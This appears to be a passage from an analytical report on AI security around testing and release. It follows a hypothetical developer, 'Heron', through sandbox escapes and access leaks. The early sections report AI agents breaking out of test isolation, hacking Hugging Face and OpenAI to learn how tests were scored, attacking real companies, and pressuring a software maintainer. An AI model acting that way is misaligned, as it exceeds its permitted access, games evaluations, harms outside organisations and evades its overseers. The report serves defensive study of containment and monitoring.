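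By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, through the same service but a different, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, going from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part, and no person told them to do this. OpenAI first thought they were looking for the test's answers. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist, from organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' records and concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

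Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. It switched to an open model it could run itself.

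On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity in its own systems, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Almost eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the alert that stopped the tests. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand, because responders had traced the activity to the company's own test rather than an intruder. The decision of 7 July is harder to defend, because by then they knew that agents had taken control of a shared system. Fixing the known flaw did not address the agents' tendency to look for other flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

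### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also used one account on each of four other services.

At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and its report mentions no theft of weights. But an outside attacker with the same access would have been well placed to go further. The incident supports the SL5 Task Force's decision to treat capable models as possible insider threats.

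### Which controls failed

Isolation failed because it depended too heavily on one shared service. Many test runs also used the same login for that service, which made it easier for agents to affect one another's work. OpenAI used the service because agents needed to install software, and supplying it internally seemed safer than letting every test machine contact the internet.

Monitoring failed because OpenAI did not use its most suitable tool on these tests. The tool, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, covered most internal coding and many training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation, when it already knew what to look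 for.

Staff did too little about the alerts they did receive. They treated the early July break-in as a security incident and fixed the flaw behind it, but OpenAI says it had not yet understood what the agents' communication and internet access meant for containment.

The incident supports the hypothesis that suspending controls makes a transition dangerous. It is weaker evidence that rebuilt systems are especially fragile. Agents got through the new software service within about two days, but they used a flaw in the product that the rebuild had not created. The first signs came from routine training, so the risk did not begin with the test.

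### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. It later found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, so finding every copy took almost another week, even in an emergency. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

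It also initially cut off all outgoing network access from the test machines. The new design allows connections only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk code has to run in a separate virtual machine behind two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so a flaw in one layer should not be enough to let an agent out.

The two-week pause in some frontier training was part of this response, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

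OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop a category of tests at once, and eventually to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

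Pausing within an hour of the action would have been fast enough to interrupt the break-in at Hugging Face, which took most of a day to spread. Under the new rule, staff also need a reason to continue a test, instead of needing one to stop it as they did in June. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so it would have stopped the June test only if someone or the software had rated its alert that severe.

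Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing across the industry. OpenAI's new isolation layers are preventive, so his criticism may be partly out of date, but no outside audit of them appears to be public.

### What outsiders found missing

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. OpenAI's 37-page report met only part of that request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Those instructions may not have told the agents which systems were off limits. Forlini also found the report less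 technical than Hugging Face's own, which included evidence from its systems.

OpenAI set the scope of the independent review as 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 complete records of agents' work. They could not investigate the earlier signs in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review. Wijk and colleagues say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

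The review is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but not on why staff let the tests continue. The only public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI, which said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. METR has since counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. It wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

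### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Within two days it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a testing company, had supplied the environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

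In one incident, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems before an automatic security check removed it.

Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed some runs with internet access, including one in January 2026 that was a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

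Rare failures like these are easy to miss. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of records after most tests had finished. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

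On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular said the cause was exactly the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full account once its investigation was complete.

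In May, Gemini models entered three companies' systems, again in a test run by Irregular. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google confirmed the incident only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found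 no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute stopped all runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up real-time monitoring for the test.

| Tester | Internet access | Control that failed | Outside targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got through | Isolation that relied on a shared service | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services |
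| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Configuration of an outside company's test environment | Real organisations in four incidents |
| Meta | Open by mistake | The same | One company |
| Google | Open by mistake | The same company's configuration | Three companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Limits on what agents could do online | A software project and several people |

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, while the agents in the other cases found an open connection. A lab can prevent open connections by checking its settings before each test, but preventing a breakout requires barriers that hold even when a capable agent finds a new flaw.

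Where details are public, the tests also had much in common. The models ran without their usual filters and without monitoring that could stop a harmful action immediately. The organisations relied on a single main barrier, or had none between the agents and the internet. Anthropic admits this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Tasks that agents could not complete also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. This 22% of the test accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In some of the UK institute's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. Checking that each task has a solution is therefore a security measure as well as good test design. It would not have been enough by itself, because some of the institute's agents misbehaved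 even when they had everything they needed.

### Fully offline or realistic?

Running tests offline is the obvious remedy. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the same presumably applies to Meta's, Google's and the UK institute's. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards and containment requirements.

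OpenAI disconnected its test machines from the internet, but they could still reach a service that was connected. A test is fully offline only if no machine the agent can reach, directly or through others, has a route to the internet. The test machines also have to be separate from the developer's own network, because an agent in an offline sandbox would be unable to reach Hugging Face but could still harm the developer if it had access to a store of passwords.

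The argument for internet access is that real attackers have it. The UK institute allowed it so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. If Heron performs badly offline only because it cannot download a common program, its developer may underestimate it and release it with safeguards that are too weak.

Tests can achieve much of this realism without a live connection. Heron's developer could load common tools onto the test network in advance, copy the necessary web pages and build imitation companies for the agent to attack. This takes work, and staff will not foresee everything an agent might need. A missing file can also make a task impossible, which is how the first known attempt to get past OpenAI's restrictions began in May. Developers therefore need to check tasks more carefully when they test offline.

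Offline tests can't answer some questions. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for how the newer models would behave on the real internet. Finding out would require a live test, which could harm strangers.

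The organisations have moved towards similar rules on internet access. Anthropic now expects cybersecurity tests to run offline by default and considers exceptions for outside testers only if it can reliably detect and stop actions beyond the agreed scope. The UK institute requires a specific justification for internet access. OpenAI bars direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks.

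These rules are a sensible compromise, because most tests of hacking skill measure whether an agent can defeat a particular piece of software, and a copy of that software works just as well offline. A live connection is easier to justify for studying behaviour on the internet itself. Even then, the tester needs a list of permitted targets and a monitor that can block an action before it happens. Reading the agent's reasoning afterwards is a weaker safeguard. One of Anthropic's newer monitors of that kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

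Testers can also leave more safeguards on. A filter that blocks all hacking would ruin a test of hacking skill, but an instruction to stay within the exercise usually would not. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when they had the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Anthropic now asks testers to tell the model not to use the internet, for example, instead of claiming that it has no access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network lets the model online.

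Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that, as agents become more capable, better security alone will not prevent such incidents. Even an offline sandbox usually needs one connection, to the machines that run the model. Those machines hold the weights in usable form, so Heron's developer should let only requests and answers through that connection and keep its credentials outside the sandbox.

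## Giving outside testers and contractors access before release

If only Heron's own staff tested the model, customers and governments would have to take the company's word for the results, so Heron invites outsiders to examine it before release. Contractors are already involved, because they write and grade much of the training material. Each of these outsiders needs an account, documents or a desk in the building, and every time Heron provides one, it has one more thing to protect.

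### Who gets in

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign such agreements with US and UK bodies, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two countries' institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

Independent evaluators are research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that it had worked with both. It said it had also given its outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

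Developers also hire specialists for particular questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise, compared with a novice.

Data and grading contractors are probably the largest outside group with access before release. They write example answers, set tasks and judge what the model produces. Developers often recruit them through a supplier, so a developer may not know each person who works on its model.

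| Form of access | Typical holder | What a stolen account would expose | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Red-teamers and invited users | Use of an unreleased model; answers for distillation | Close the account |
| A version with fewer refusals | Biology and cybersecurity testers | Help that the public version would refuse | Close the account; the answers are gone |
| Reasoning traces and checkpoints, through an interface | Independent evaluators | How training changed the model; richer material for distillation | Close the account; copied traces are gone |
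| Internal documents and logs | Evaluators working inside the lab | Know-how and unfixed weaknesses | Fix the weaknesses; the know-how is gone |
| Weights on the lab's premises | Researchers who study the model's internals | The model itself, if the file can leave the room | None |
| Training tasks and grading guides | Data contractors | What the developer is teaching and how it scores answers | Change the tasks |

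By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends to release. It grants deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when a test requires it. For GPT-5, cybersecurity and biology testers tried versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations read the model's reasoning.

OpenAI also offered "zero-data retention where needed", which normally means the company does not keep the testers' requests or the model's answers. This protects the testers' questions, some of which are sensitive. But it leaves less evidence if an intruder uses a tester's account, so a developer that grants it needs another way to notice misuse, such as an alert when traffic suddenly rises.

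Contracts add a legal barrier. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and sample terms treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Such terms may deter a tester who has a reputation to lose, but they do not bind someone who has stolen the tester's password.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

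The failure began at another organisation, when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. The code collected login details from companies that installed it. The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

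An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. Four terabytes is twice the size of a Heron checkpoint. The gang published samples that appeared to contain workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and the gang had a motive to exaggerate.

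Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its current projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic also opened an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). None of the three appears to have published its findings, so it remains unknown how badly the breach compromised their training secrets.

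The Mercor breach also exposed contractors' own data, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). One of the suits affects more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. The plaintiffs also object that Mercor collected too much data about them. Screenshots can help a company check on remote workers, but stored screenshots also record any confidential tasks that were on the screen.

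The breach fits the prediction that more losses will occur at recipients than on the developer's own cluster. It also put three competing labs at risk at once, because they shared a supplier. No source reports that Mercor held any weights, but information from the leak reportedly helped a group gain unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

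### Stored keys at Braintrust

Braintrust sells tools that companies use to evaluate and monitor AI systems. To run tests, it stores its customers' API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. On 4 May 2026 it discovered that hackers had entered one of its cloud accounts and had probably been able to reach these keys. The next day it urged customers to replace them, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust confirmed that the incident affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their AI use.

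There is no report that any of the keys gave access to an unreleased model. But an outside tester might well store a key to Heron in a tool like this one, perhaps without telling Heron's developer. The developer could reduce the risk by issuing keys that work only from the tester's network and only during the test.

### The artists who opened Sora to the public

On 26 November 2024, before OpenAI had released its video generator Sora, some of the artists it had invited to try Sora put up a web page where anyone could generate videos with it. In an open letter, they objected that about 300 artists were doing unpaid testing and giving the product good publicity, and that OpenAI had to approve any video before they could share it. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that the artists did not have to give feedback. According to the group, OpenAI suspended early access for all the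 artists about three hours after the page went up.

The security damage was small because no weights left OpenAI and the company released Sora to paying customers less than two weeks later. The same protest with a helpful-only version of Heron could have been serious, since three hours is long enough for many strangers to get dangerous answers. Two-factor logins or better encryption would not have helped, because the artists were using access that OpenAI had given them. Limits on how much each account can generate would have restricted the leak, and fairer terms might have prevented it.

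### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

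The three give different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

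Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

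The letter also denies that the three were the source of a news article about OpenAI's Astra model. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. It describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says internal policies were still being developed during it.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

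Public information does not show who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. A company can have good reasons to keep such details private, but without them other employees cannot tell what is allowed. The letter calls for clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would help both researchers and the company show whether a disclosure was permitted.

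If Wang's account is accurate, the case also involves an ordinary failure of access control, because a permission stayed active after it was no longer needed, even though the person who held it had asked the company to cancel it. The dismissals therefore do not show that outside scrutiny causes leaks. No one has publicly identified any harm to OpenAI from information that reached METR.

### Why outside scrutiny needs deep access

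Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release and send it questions. This works less well now that models increasingly recognise tests, because a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Clues to such behaviour may appear only during training. In *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, Сизов (2026) relays an argument by Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI, that evaluators who compare checkpoints can find out when a worrying behaviour began. They could also inspect the tasks that rewarded it and check a company's statements against its logs.

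The July incident at OpenAI supports this argument, because questioning the finished model would not have allowed the outside reviewers to correct the company's first explanation of the agents' motives.

But the material needed for such a review is also what a rival would most like to have. A series of Heron's checkpoints, with their training tasks and logs, would reveal far more about how to build the next model than the released product does. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic works through evaluators because some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company shows this information to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

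In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The three researchers had feared that their dismissal would end the work with METR, but it has not.

The dispute is now about how much access outside assessors get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access will not be comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed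 free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

"Employee-like" access is a poor target for security. Some OpenAI employees have complained that staff can already see too much, and giving outsiders the same broad access would make that problem worse. Evaluators need deep access to what they are investigating, such as one training run, but seldom need the plans for the next product. The drawback of narrow access is that evaluators may not know what to ask for until they have looked around. As a partial solution, Transluce can request more access as it goes, and it will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

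### Ways to limit exposure, and their price

When evaluators work inside a company, it doesn't have to send copies of its data out to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluators inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls than they could from outside. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, using devices OpenAI provides. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

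A secure room like this protects weights and documents well, but it makes the evaluators dependent on their host. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides what they may see, and lets them use only some of their own tools. An organisation in another country would also have to send people to San Francisco for weeks, which few small groups can afford.

Conversations with employees are harder to arrange. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule reduces the risk of an unplanned disclosure, but a worried employee may stay silent if the company will learn of the contact. A better rule for Heron would let evaluators interview anyone on the relevant team privately, while still requiring documents and files to go through a recorded channel.

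Each tester should also have a personal account that expires. Suppose 200 outsiders have accounts on Heron, and an intruder has a one in a thousand chance of compromising each account in a given month. Over a one-month test, the chance that at least one account is compromised is about 18%. If nobody closes the accounts for a year, it rises to about 91%. Personal accounts also let the developer cut off one person instead of everyone, as OpenAI did with the Sora artists. Expiry dates cause little disruption in a short test. They could cause more in the continuous assessments that GovAI recommends, since an evaluator could lose access halfway through an investigation if the company is slow to renew it.

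Recording the testers' sessions would help catch both intruders and dishonest testers. It would also show the company which questions the evaluators ask, so the company could prepare the model for them. To prevent this, someone other than the model's developers could hold the recordings and open them only after an alarm. At OpenAI this could be the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is already due to receive the unredacted version of Transluce's findings.

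Security standards for evaluators would help where recipients' security is weakest. After tests at two outside organisations escaped their intended limits, OpenAI (2026) promised to review what it expects of testers, including how they isolate tests, handle credentials and decide when to stop. Only a few large firms might be able to meet a strict standard, and one firm's mistake would then affect many labs, as Irregular's did. Labs could pay for smaller groups' security, but relying on labs for money also threatens those groups' independence. Transluce accepts computing and equipment from OpenAI but no payment.

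Sometimes outsiders can check a developer's testing without access to the model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them itself to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. OpenAI says that outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and that it changed its process in response. OpenAI did not have to give the reviewers the more dangerous fine-tuned model, but they had to trust that the company had shown them everything relevant.

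Controls on publication protect secrets after testers' access ends. OpenAI may ask Transluce and Apollo Research to remove confidential information from their reports, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that someone could exploit, but a delay past release would deprive customers of the warning when they most need it.

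The ban on results about internal models is harder to defend. Outside scrutiny may matter most for these models, because no customer can examine them. Testers can also report in general terms that a safeguard failed without revealing how the model works.

The known leaks give little reason to start by restricting evaluators. Mercor was a supplier with tens of thousands of workers, Braintrust was a tool that stored other companies' keys, and the Sora artists were a large group with shallow access. None of these cases involved a small, supervised team with deep access. Such teams are too new for their record to prove they are safe, and a leak from one could be far more damaging. But a developer with limited time would probably reduce its risk more by finding out which suppliers hold its training tasks and keys than by limiting which documents a small, supervised team can see.

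## Limited and staged releases

After outside testing, Heron's developer could sell the model to everyone at once, but many labs prefer a staged release, in which a few chosen users get the model first and the developer widens access later. These users normally get an account on the developer's service. Sometimes they get the weights themselves, and then the developer can do much less if one of them breaks the rules.

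### Why labs start with a few users

A flaw in the safeguards does less damage among 50 customers than among 50 million, so a developer can use the first stage to find and fix problems. If the model is good at hacking, a limited release also gives defenders a head start. Anthropic gave this reason when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, in tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks.

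Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let organisations responsible for important software fix such flaws first, and offered $100 million in usage credits. The Next Web lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* puts the total at 40 firms, which may exclude the launch partners.

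The head start had some effect. Within two weeks, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. About nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards (South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026)). By then, attackers using it could not have exploited those 271 flaws against people who had updated their browsers.

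Choosing a model's first users is difficult, and a lab can leave out an organization that should have access. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, apparently still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos when uninvited users were already trying it, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

### Why the announcement attracts intruders

Interest in unauthorised access is likely to peak between a model's announcement and its general release, when the model is publicly known but few people can get it legitimately. Before the announcement, few outsiders know the model exists, and after general release they can buy an account.

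*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published an unusually detailed, 244-page account of the model's capabilities and risks, the first time it had released such a document without putting the model on sale. From this account and the names of the launch partners, outsiders could learn what the model could do and which companies had it.

Keeping the model secret would also have had drawbacks. Outside researchers and governments could not have prepared for a model they didn't know about, and the secret probably would not have lasted with thousands of people at dozens of organisations using it. *Fortune* had already found details of the model in a publicly accessible database before the launch. A developer should therefore assume that its access controls will be tested hardest within hours of the announcement.

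### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model since launch day. The channel's members collected information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

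One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and information from the Mercor breach to reach Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The failure was in the contractor's environment, where access granted for other work apparently also worked for the restricted model. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and blamed contractor access and shared credentials, among other things.

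The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and did not use it for hacking. This account comes largely from the group's side, and Anthropic has not published logs that would confirm it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. That is reassuring about the weights, but the group could have misused the model without touching those systems.

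The result of the inquiry does not appear to be public, so it is unknown when Anthropic closed the access, how many people had used it, and whether the company had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. The group could still use the model when the story came out.

The group used the model without authorisation, though some headlines described the model as leaked. The group sent requests and read the answers, and there is no report that anyone took the weights. Without the weights, the group could not have kept running the model once Anthropic cut off access.

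David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 50 organisations each give Heron to 60 people, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month. The chance of at least one lapse is about 26% a month. With 200 organisations, it rises to about 70%.

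Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group had access, China must already have had it too. That is possible, since a state has more skilled hackers than a chat group. But the group happened to include someone with a contractor's access, and no public evidence shows that a state found this or any other way in.

Of the incidents described so far, this one best fits the theory that transitions are risky. It began on the day Anthropic gave new users access, and it happened at an outside company. But the contractor had access before the launch, so part of the weakness already existed during ordinary work.

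In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said each new partner would have to meet its security requirements before getting access (9to5Mac, 2026). By Lindner's reasoning, the expansion raised the overall risk unless the requirements cut the risk from each organisation to about a quarter of what it had been.

### When early recipients pass on the weights

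Meta and Mistral lost control of models in a different way, because they had given the files to early users. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, in early March, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread widely. That July it released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

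In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that performed surprisingly well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that could help the company identify it. A watermark may deter other customers from leaking a model, but it doesn't prevent people who have already downloaded a leaked copy from using it.

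Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outside recipients, so nobody needed to break into either company to obtain them. Once the weights were handed over, protection depended on the recipients' honesty and the companies' terms of use. In the Mythos case, Anthropic still ran the model, so it could end the access, replace the credentials, search its logs for dangerous requests and warn anyone whose systems the group had targeted. A developer whose weights are circulating can ask websites to remove them and take the customer to court, but it cannot see what people do with the copies. This is a strong reason to keep the weights of a model with dangerous skills on the developer's own service throughout the first stage.

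### Mistakes around a launch

A launch requires new web pages, software packages and menu entries, often made by several teams working to a deadline. In spring 2026, mistakes in this routine work exposed information at both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of these mistakes left details of Mythos in a public database.

The second came on 31 March, when Anthropic published an update to its coding tool Claude Code that mistakenly included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file. The file let anyone read 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026), which traces the error to one missing line in a configuration file. Thousands of copies appeared within hours. The code included some of the product's defences against distillation, so Anthropic may have had to change them.

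Representative Josh Gottheimer then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, warning that the United States would lose its competitive edge if others replicated Claude (Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026)). The exposed files could help a rival build a similar coding tool around its own model, but the rival could not use them to replicate Claude because they contained the software around the model and not its weights.

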